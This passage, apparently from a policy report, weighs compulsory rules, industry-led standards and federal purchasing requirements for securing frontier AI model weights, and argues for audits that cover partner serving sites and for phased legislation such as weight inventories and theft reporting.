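Compulsory rules also have drawbacks. They may burden small companies, slow useful work and become outdated as hardware changes. Mitch and colleagues think an industry-led system could draw on engineers' practical knowledge, and that companies might more sincerely follow rules they helped write. But such a system needs members, and a developer that finds an SL4 measure too expensive can decline to join, so the organizers have a reason to keep the requirements easy.

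Federal purchasing rules are a middle course. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argues that they would work much like regulation of the whole market, because many developers depend on cloud companies that sell to the government. Mitch and colleagues are more cautious because the rules would bind only companies that want federal business. The Pentagon's eight agreements suggest that this group is large, but Anthropic's exclusion from them shows that a political dispute can remove a leading developer from it. Cloud companies could also apply the stricter rules only in their government regions.

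The system's audits must include partners' sites, no matter who runs it. If one of a fleet's 20 sites has a serious flaw, an auditor who visits three at random has only a 15% chance of visiting that site. A common standard would make wider coverage cheaper, because several developers could rely on one audit of a cloud region they all use. The auditor would still have to check each developer's keys, software and staff permissions separately.

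The case for compulsory standards is strongest for models whose theft could cause a catastrophe. The immediate obstacle is the lack of a finished standard for inspectors to apply to serving sites. IAPS proposes developing one in phases, beginning with current good practice, and says governments could then use it in purchasing and export rules. Legislators could start with requirements developers can already meet, such as keeping an inventory of every copy of the weights and reporting theft promptly. They could add protection against theft by leading states as the necessary hardware becomes available.
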